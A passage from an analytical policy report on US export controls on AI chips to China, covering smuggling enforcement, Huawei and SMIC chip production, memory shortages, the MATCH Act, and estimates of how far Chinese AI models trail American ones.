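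Authorities in Southeast Asia are pursuing other cases. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation that Epoch AI estimates involved about 10,000 H100s. A Chinese national faces charges over 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the total would be about 7,300.

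### Enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is small for the amount of trade it has to police. Its 2025 budget for all its work was about $191 million, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026. For years, a single BIS officer in Singapore handled on-site checks across Southeast Asia and Australia. In 2023, BIS made about 1,500 such checks worldwide, for every kind of controlled product. Inside China, its inspectors need the cooperation of the Ministry of Commerce, which opposes the controls.

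The government therefore depends heavily on the companies it regulates. It asked Nvidia to look for chips at Megaspeed that Nvidia had sold, although Nvidia had much to lose if they were missing. Rhodium Group cites press reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The Justice Department later took over the investigation.

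Prosecutors have been more active recently. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four federal cases over Nvidia chips since 2025. Such cases can deter large companies from taking part in smuggling, but they usually come long after the chips have reached China.

Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025. In October 2026, its officials intercepted $12.2 million of servers bound for another Asian country, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The shipment's value is less than 0.5% of the gap Juniewicz found in two years of Malaysian and Chinese trade records.

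Location checks on chips would help most with cases like Megaspeed. If all 136,000 chips had regularly reported their locations, Nvidia would not have had to search warehouses, and officials would have known within days if thousands had stopped responding. But the Chip Security Act would apply to new exports, so it would not locate the hundreds of thousands of chips probably already in China. Enforcing it would also take enough investigators to follow up when chips stop responding.

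### What the November 2026 rule could remove

If everyone obeys the new rule, it will mainly reduce renting outside the United States, because it does not restrict American data centers. Rogelberg reports an estimate that those data centers provide 13% of China's remote access. If so, about 890,000 of Zakaria's rented H100-equivalents are in other countries, or 31% of the total supply in the table. The rule could remove at most that much of the existing supply. The actual loss will be smaller, because the rule does not restrict small rentals or recommender systems, and BIS may license some other rentals.

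The effect could be larger on growth than on existing supply. The October forecast was that Chinese companies would add 1.8 million H100-equivalents of rented computing power by the end of 2027, and many of the data centers that would supply it do not have their chips yet. BIS can stop these projects more easily than it can force an operator with working chips to drop a tenant.

Diverted chips that are already in China will stay there. The license requirements for Malaysia and four other countries and Nvidia's reported halt to server shipments in the region should make further smuggling harder. But Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source of smuggled chips is re-export from the United States. If they are right, tighter controls in Southeast Asia will have a limited effect unless American sellers also check their domestic customers more carefully.

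### Data that would settle the dispute

Customer records from cloud companies would narrow the range the most, because renting is the largest and most uncertain source. BIS would need to know who ultimately owns each large customer, the number and type of chips it rents, and where the data center is. It could publish totals by country without naming customers. License applications under the new rule will provide some of this information by February 2027, but they will not cover American data centers or small contracts. The Biden administration proposed in January 2024 requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, and a rule like that would provide much of the missing information.

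To check for smuggling, an independent auditor could compare the serial numbers of chips Nvidia sold in Southeast Asia with those of chips running there. At Megaspeed, the auditor would also need dated operating records, since a chip in Malaysia today may have been elsewhere a year ago. A published audit could confirm that 50,000 chips belong in the estimates or remove them, and it would help researchers judge how much smuggling goes undetected.

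Customs services in Taiwan, Malaysia and the United States could match individual server shipments by model and serial number to tell AI servers from ordinary ones and legal H200s from smuggled chips. China could settle how many licensed H200s it has imported by publishing the figure, but it has little reason to, because Washington could then see how much Chinese companies still depend on American chips.

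## How far Chinese-made chips can replace American ones for training

Aqib Zakaria estimates that Chinese-made chips already supply nearly a third of the computing power that Chinese developers use. To replace the rest, China's chipmakers would have to produce many more chips and make them good enough for large training runs, which is harder than making them good enough to run finished models.

### Why training is harder than inference

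A substitute for Nvidia's hardware for training needs fast arithmetic, fast memory, fast links to thousands of other chips, and software that keeps them all working for weeks. The whole cluster works through each training step together, so one failed chip can stop all the others. Inference, or running a trained model, is less demanding because a company can run a chatbot on many small groups of chips that work independently. If one group breaks down, the others take over its users.

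While training Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If restarting and repeating lost work takes 15 minutes each time, the cluster loses about 8% of its time. If the chips failed five times as often, it would lose about 40%.

Errors also do more damage in training. A faulty calculation during inference spoils one answer, but in training it can enter the weights and disrupt the rest of the run. Software is another difficulty. To run a finished model, engineers adapt a fixed set of operations to the new chip once, but researchers who train models keep changing the design, and each change may need new low-level code. Huawei first released CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, in 2018, but Epoch AI considers it years behind.

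### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

The table compares Huawei's chips with the Nvidia chips that mattered most to Chinese developers in 2026. Total processing performance (TPP) is calculated from published specifications and analysts' estimates.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chinese developers' access in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 3,200 | On sale in China |
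| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 1,600 | On sale in China |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 4,000 | Due in the last quarter |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Small licensed imports |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Rented abroad, with licenses for large rentals since November |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 | 22,000 | Sales barred, first shipments in late 2026 |

Huawei's newer chips are slower at arithmetic than the 910C. The 910C and the newer 950 each combine two pieces of silicon, called dies. The 910C's dies measure about 665 square millimeters each, and TSMC reportedly made many of them. For the 950, Huawei had to rely on Chinese manufacturing, and it shrank the dies to about 400 square millimeters, probably because the Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes too many defective large ones.

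The two versions of the 950 use the same dies but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of inference, in which a model reads the user's input. It has about half the arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth of an H100, so memory slows the large multiplications in training no more, relative to the chip's arithmetic speed, than it does on the H100. The 950PR is much worse at generating text, which reinforcement learning requires in large amounts. The 950DT is better suited to generating text because it has faster memory.

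Chips rarely reach their theoretical speed, and Huawei's appear to fall further short of it than Nvidia's. The 910C has 79% of the H100's TPP, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, DeepSeek researchers found that it performed 60% as well. Press reports at the time said this result was for inference, so the 910C may do worse in training.

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips, while Nvidia's standard Blackwell rack, the GB200, links 72 processors. The Huawei system has about 1.7 times the computing power of the Nvidia rack. But SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it draws about 560 kilowatts, against 145 for the Nvidia rack, so it uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. Because China has plenty of electricity, this adds to the cost of training more than it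 limits how much training Chinese companies can do.

Huawei's next system, due in the last quarter of 2026, will connect 8,192 chips. In a Blackwell rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed, but Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips. In Huawei's system, data sent to a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much this slows the system.

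*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei used its annual conference in September to move up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months. *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (ServerNews, 2026) gives the new date as the first quarter of 2027 and the memory bandwidth as 9,600 gigabytes a second, twice the H200's. If Huawei also doubles the 950's arithmetic speed, as planned, the 960 will have a TPP of about 16,000, almost the same as the H200's. Huawei would then have a substitute, at least on paper, for the best chip Washington has licensed for China, though Rubin would still be nearly nine times as fast.

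### Chinese output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips will equal 23 million H100s. Epoch AI also puts Huawei's share of the computing power of all Chinese-made AI chips at 80%, which gives a total for China:

880,000 ÷ 0.8 = 1,100,000 H100-equivalents

1,100,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 4.8% of Nvidia's output.

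At the upper end of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's output would reach 6% of Nvidia's, and China's total about 7.5%. Epoch AI compiles its Huawei volumes from outside analysts, including SemiAnalysis, so its estimates are not independent of other estimates.

The least certain part is the 20% from other designers, which include Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren. They sell many chips, but mostly weaker ones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* reports, citing the research firm IDC, that Chinese suppliers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in China in 2025, about twice Huawei's output. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but it must compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If these designers produced twice as much computing power as Epoch AI assumes,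 China's total would rise only to 5.7% of Nvidia's.

Even if the November rule ended all chip rentals outside the United States, China would lose about 890,000 H100-equivalents, less than Chinese factories are making this year. But Chinese companies already need those new chips to keep growing, and the rule could also stop much of the expected growth in rentals.

### SMIC's capacity and yield

In September 2025, people familiar with Huawei's plans expected it to make 600,000 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across all its AI chips, according to KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026*. Many observers then saw SMIC as the main obstacle, but SMIC now probably has enough capacity, even though much of what it makes is defective.

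Yield, the share of dies that work, falls steeply with size because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimeters with a yield of 70%. At the same rate of defects, the yield for one of the 950's dies would be

0.70^(400 ÷ 137) ≈ 35%

and for one of the 910C's only about 18%. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of the smaller size, of which about 50 would work, enough for 25 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million 950s in 2026, which would take about 43,000 wafers, or 3,600 a month.

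SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Huawei's Ascend 950s would use 6% of that, or 12% if half the finished chips failed in packaging. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips take up much of the rest, but SMIC could still make far more Ascends if it had to.

SMIC makes chips more slowly than TSMC, however. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

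### The shortage of memory

HBM is the tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the last of Huawei's share to run out in 2026, and breaks down the year's production by memory source:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
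| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chips with foreign memory make up about 43% of Huawei's computing power for the year. Huawei will have to replace that memory in 2027 just to keep its output steady. The estimate for smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is speculative because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

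The main Chinese supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is CXMT, the country's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million, still less than Nvidia makes now.

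The 1% figure is probably too low as a forecast, because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory. One such chip, the 950PR, provides more than 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026, and Huawei could keep making chips like it. Its published plans do not include this, but could change if HBM remains scarce.

The investment research firm Bernstein is much more optimistic about Chinese supply. It projects that Chinese chips will meet 55% of the country's demand in 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and that production capacity will exceed demand in 2028, according to Forkast. Part of the difference comes from what each firm measures. China can supply most of a market that has shrunk because buyers cannot get Nvidia chips, and still have only a small fraction of America's computing power. But a surplus in 2028 is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's memory figures, especially since Huawei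 admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand.

### Limits on chipmaking tools and the MATCH Act

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths make finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and it has never been allowed to ship one to China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses older machines with longer-wavelength deep ultraviolet light, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and causes more defects. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made EUV machines before 2030.

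SMIC has still been able to buy many DUV machines and have them serviced. The MATCH Act, part of the pending defense bill, is meant to stop this. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, it would ban selling or servicing "chokepoint" equipment anywhere in China, such as the DUV immersion machines SMIC uses for its finest work. It would also cut off all foreign equipment, servicing and technical support to the plants of five Chinese companies, including SMIC, CXMT and Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment dropped a blanket ban on one kind of etching tool.

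ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the limit on servicing as critical. Earlier controls left China with the machines it had already bought, but these need spare parts and regular adjustment, so without service their output would gradually fall. For AI chips, the greatest effect would probably be on CXMT, which needs many new machines to expand its HBM production twentyfold. SMIC could lose some advanced capacity before Ascend production suffered.

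If allied governments did not adopt similar controls by the act's 150-day deadline, the US would apply its own rules to their companies. With Trump's signature in late December, the deadline would fall in late May 2027, so the act could have little effect on chip output before the second half of that year.

The Netherlands strongly opposes the MATCH Act. Foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said it went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026)). His main priority was to get it removed from the defense bill, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The Dutch parliament also told Congress in a letter that the act could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)). A ban would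 give Chinese toolmakers a captive market, but they would have to replace some of the most complex machines ever built.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Several Chinese companies say they have trained large models on Chinese chips. The table gives what they have disclosed.

| Model | Training on Chinese chips | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| iFlytek Spark X1 (2025) | All | iFlytek |
| Ant Ling-Plus (2025), 290 billion weights | Part, share not disclosed | Ant's technical paper and press reports |
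| Huawei Pangu Ultra (2025), 135 billion weights | All, on 8,192 Ascends | Huawei's technical report |
| Huawei Pangu Ultra MoE (2025), 718 billion weights | All, on about 6,000 Ascends | Huawei's technical report |
| Zhipu GLM-Image (2026), 16 billion weights | All, on Ascends | Zhipu and Huawei |

The best documented of these is Pangu Ultra, which Huawei trained on 13.2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this took

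6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

or about 28% of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Huawei reported that the chips reached more than half of their theoretical speed, which would be very good on Nvidia hardware too. The larger Pangu Ultra MoE uses only some of its weights for each token and so requires more communication between chips. On that model they reached 30%.

Huawei has a commercial interest in these figures, and no outside group has repeated the training runs. Still, the figures are detailed enough to be credible evidence that Ascend chips can train a large model when the engineers who designed the chips run the training, though they are weaker evidence that a customer could do the same.

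iFlytek has had more reason than most to try, because it has been on the US Entity List since 2019. One of its executives said in 2025 that work with Huawei had raised the Ascend 910B's efficiency in training a reasoning model from 20% of that of Nvidia's chips to nearly 80%. The starting point suggests how much work a new customer may face. Ant reported that cheaper chips cut the cost of training on a trillion tokens by about 20%, to 5.1 million yuan, but that small changes in hardware or model design could make the error rate jump. Ant also used AMD chips, so the saving does not show what Chinese chips would achieve alone.

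Claims that a model can run on Chinese chips are easily mistaken for claims that it was trained on them. When Zhipu released GLM-5, a language model with 744 billion weights, in February 2026, it named Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese suppliers whose chips could run it. Some websites then reported that Zhipu had trained the whole model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Tao (2026) notes in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that open-source software supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Ascend systems, but that support is for running the model.

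In the best-known failure, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, with help from Huawei engineers. The Financial Times reported that they never completed a successful training run, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascends for inference. The account relies on unnamed sources, but it fits a Gulf News article from that September, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, which says a later Ascend might be powerful enough to train models for major clients, "not just operate them".

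DeepSeek is still interested in Huawei's chips and, according to Gerke in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster linked to the 950DT. If each 950DT needs about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the system's power, as the 910C does, a gigawatt would run about 670,000 of them. That is twice Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 950DT production for 2026, so DeepSeek would have to build the cluster over several years or use other chips too.

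No company is known to have trained a frontier model entirely on Chinese chips. Epoch AI has estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly 50 times as many as Pangu Ultra. At the 30% efficiency of Huawei's larger model, a developer would need about 250,000 910Cs to perform that many operations in 100 days. Huawei could supply them, but that one training run would need more than half of the 910Cs it is making in 2026.

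Chinese companies' large orders for the H200 also suggest that Ascends can't fully replace American chips for training, since many of the buyers already had access to Ascends. Even analysts quoted in China's state press are cautious. Xiang Ligang, a telecom industry expert, told Tao that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive. Chen Jing, of a Chinese research institute, said Ascend and Cambricon chips could already handle many inference tasks.

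### Whether the controls caused the Chinese chip effort

China was working to make its own chips before the US controls, although critics of the controls often say they pushed it to do so. The government set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan. The following year, its Made in China 2025 plan set a target of supplying 70% of core components and materials domestically by 2025. Cambricon and CXMT both started in 2016, and Huawei announced its Ascend line in 2018, before the US put it on the Entity List. In July 2022, three months before the first general chip rule, analysts found a 7-nanometer chip from SMIC in a bitcoin mining machine.

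Some of the later effort responded to American pressure, even before the AI chip controls began in 2022. The US cut the Chinese phone maker ZTE off from American parts in 2018 and put Huawei and SMIC on the Entity List over the next two years. But the main policy and several of the main companies came before any of these measures.

Demand for Chinese AI chips has grown quickly since 2022. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to IDC, down from the 95% it says it had before the controls. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, based on existing orders for the 950PR. China's government created a third chip fund in 2024, about two and a half times the size of the first.

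US controls caused part of this growth, since companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips have to buy something else. Beijing's pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips caused part of it too, and China's computing needs grew so fast that Huawei would probably have sold more anyway. The sales figures don't show how much of the growth came from each cause.

Higher sales also did not always mean more Chinese manufacturing. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. But Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in Taiwan by getting around the controls. At two dies per chip, that was enough for the estimated shipments for both years.

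The argument that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking is strongest for memory and software. Before December 2024, Huawei could buy HBM from Samsung, and CXMT had little chance of winning that business. Now Huawei needs all the HBM that CXMT can make. CANN, Huawei's software for its AI chips, also improves as more developers use it.

The controls have probably hurt Huawei's chips more than they have helped them. TSMC made the first Ascend 910 in 2019 on one of the best processes then available. If Huawei were still a TSMC customer, it could use the same processes as Nvidia and buy memory from the same suppliers.

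## How far the limits slow China's most capable models

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, and Chinese chips cannot yet make up the difference. But China's best models are usually less than a year behind America's best. Money, talent and access to the outputs of American models also affect that gap, so its size alone is not a measure of how much the US limits have slowed China.

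### The measured gap

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap between the two countries is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap has not narrowed steadily. Chinese developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI's first such model.

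The number of months that a gap in points represents depends on how fast the frontier is rising. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of eight points should equal about seven months. Yet Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download, most of them Chinese) have trailed closed ones by eight points but only four months. Both figures can be right if the frontier rose unusually fast in early 2026, gaining about eight points in four months.

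The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI uses a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model, so it can compare models tested on different tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, which Zhipu released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched an American model released four months earlier.

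The choice of test matters a great deal, as some of CAISI's results show (in percent).

| Test | Test set | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (high school mathematics) | Public | 98.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Public | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
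| ExploitBench (exploiting browser flaws) | Public | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The mathematics test is too easy to reveal any gap. GLM-5.2 scores close to GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, whose problems are public, but about half as high as GPT-5.5 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Zhipu may have trained GLM-5.2 on problems like those in SWE-bench Verified, but the comparison does not prove this because PortBench also tests a different skill.

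Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, seemed to contradict the usual estimates of a six-to-12-month gap between the best US and Chinese models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at building web pages on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had already found that the gap "has closed almost completely". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

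Kimi K3 did less well in other comparisons. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) tallied the results Moonshot had published for 35 tests. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best model until June, on 30 of them, but its successor, Fable 5, on only 12. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the newest American models at hacking. But Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the model second only to Fable 5 on a private test of office work.

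In October, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three points behind the leader (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index, with 60% of it based on private test sets or answers. On the new version, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. The gap grew to 12 points because the tests changed, not the models. The new tests leave more room for differences at the top, and the wider gap suggests that the old ones made the models look too similar.

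EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the same model reached the level of one closed American model within 93 days, on a separate index that tracks progress over time. Together, the 2026 results suggest that released Chinese models trail American ones by roughly three to eight months, with the higher figures more likely on difficult private tests.

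Unreleased models probably make the real gap longer. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations in April 2026 and did not release a model of the same class to the public until June. Measuring the gap from the public release makes it two months shorter. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro only with publicly released models, but included Mythos Preview when it tested GLM-5.2. Chinese developers may hold models back too, although start-ups such as Moonshot have strong reasons to release theirs quickly.

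### The training compute of Chinese and American models

American developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, but several Chinese developers disclose enough for others to estimate it. The table's estimates use the usual rule of thumb, counting only the weights a model uses for each token. The figure for xAI's Grok 4 is Epoch AI's estimate.

| Model | Released | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) |
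|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | about 33 trillion | about 1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | not published | not published | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

Grok 4 used about 50 times as much training compute as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out nine months later. That ratio is somewhat too high, because the estimate for Grok 4 includes reinforcement learning and the Chinese figures don't. Grok 4 was also unusually large for its time. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it probably took more compute to train. If Kimi K3 uses 3% of its weights for each token, as Kimi K2 does, and Moonshot trained it on 40 trillion tokens,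 its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and other work besides the final training runs of released models. A developer's total computing power is therefore a better guide to how fast it can progress than the amount it uses for a final training run. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, and that the United States has about nine times as much as China.

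### A simple model of the delay

A short formula converts such ratios into time. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in methods. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g each year and the follower always has 1/k as much. The follower then reaches the leader's level from d years earlier, where

g^d = k, so d = ln k ÷ ln g.

For k = 10 and g = 15, the delay is 0.85 years, or about 10 months. The growth rate, g, is uncertain. Epoch AI's 2024 estimates of growth in compute and improvement in methods give a g of 12. If compute grows fivefold a year instead of fourfold, g is 15. If compute grows fourfold but methods improve only 1.5-fold a year, g is 6. The table gives the delay in months for each rate.

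| Computing power compared | k | g = 6 | g = 12 | g = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer in each country | 3.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| The two countries | 9 | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| Training of Grok 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 26 | 19 | 17 |

The first row fits the observed average of seven months best. This only weakly supports the formula, since plausible inputs give anything from half a year to two years. The estimate in the last row is much too high, which suggests either that Chinese developers get more out of each operation than the formula assumes, or that xAI got less.

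The formula is more useful for estimating what a change in computing power would do, because the answer does not depend on the initial value of k. With g at 12, halving China's computing power adds

ln 2 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.28 years,

or a little over three months. Rhodium Group expects a halving of about this size if the United States ends remote access, smuggling and H200 licenses. The November 2026 rule alone could remove at most 31% of China's existing supply, which would add less than two months. In the other direction, the two million H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by January 2026 would have increased their computing power by about 70%, bringing them two and a half months closer.

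These effects are small because effective compute grows so quickly that a few months of progress make up for a large cut in compute. A lasting difference in growth rates matters more. If China's effective compute grew ninefold a year and America's twelvefold, the delay would lengthen by about 1.4 months every year.

The formula assumes that both countries know the same methods, devote the same share of their chips to research and training, and turn effective compute into ability equally well. The delay is longer than the formula gives if American developers keep an important method secret, and shorter if Chinese developers copy American results.

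A country can also concentrate its chips. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced computing power and OpenAI had 5 to 10%. In its scenario, China combines about two thirds of its computing power in one national project. This concentration is the paper's main reason for expecting a fivefold American advantage to produce a lead of only three to six months.

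A combined effort would leave fewer chips for everything else. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have less effect on a single training run than on a country's whole AI ecosystem. A developer short of chips can still prioritize its main training run, but then has to run fewer experiments or serve fewer users. The delay in a country's best model can therefore understate how much the limits hold back its AI work as a whole.

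### What Chinese developers say about shortages

DeepSeek has been the most open about its need for chips. The Institute for Progress quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money has never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In its December 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because of "fewer total training FLOPs". When it released V4 Pro in April 2026, DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end computing power severely limited how many requests the model could handle. It expected to cut prices once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume.

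Other developers described similar problems at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers used most of the team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote large amounts to research on its next models. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American developers within three to five years at 20% or less. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said the gap with the United States might be widening.

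Zhipu also limited daily sales of its subscription for programmers in January 2026, and when it released GLM-5 the next month, it said it had been "pushing every chip to its limit" just to serve existing users. DeepSeek had stopped selling API credit for almost three weeks in February 2025 because its servers were full. In November 2025, Moonshot engineers answering questions online said the H800s they used were not as good as the best chips in the United States, and that they were "outnumbered as well".

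Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. It said it still had enough for its own use and that the shortage mainly limited how much computing power it could rent to customers. This agrees with RAND's argument that chip limits affect services before they affect a developer's best model. Lin's account is less reassuring for developers, because Alibaba's researchers were competing with its customers for chips.

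David Feith, a former White House official who supports the limits, points to such statements by Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and others as evidence that the limits work. They are good evidence of a shortage, but American companies also complain they cannot get enough chips. A developer may blame a disappointing model on a lack of computing power, or exaggerate a shortage to attract investors. It may also play down a shortage to please Beijing, which wants China to look self-reliant. DeepSeek's paper and Tencent's spending are more convincing than general complaints because each shows something specific the company could not do.

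DeepSeek's R2 is the best-known model that seems to have been delayed by a shortage of suitable chips. The company reportedly tried to train it on Ascend chips and failed. DeepSeek never announced a release date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

### Efficient training and open publication

DeepSeek-V3 became the standard example of how a developer can save computing power. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many of its weights in separate groups, called experts, and uses a small network to select a few groups for each token. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek also did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It had the chips exchange data while they calculated, which made up for much of the H800's slower interconnect.

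DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B and did better on many tests. DeepSeek estimated that the training run cost $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip. This estimate excludes salaries and earlier experiments. In a 2025 paper in Nature, the company reported that the additional training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000.

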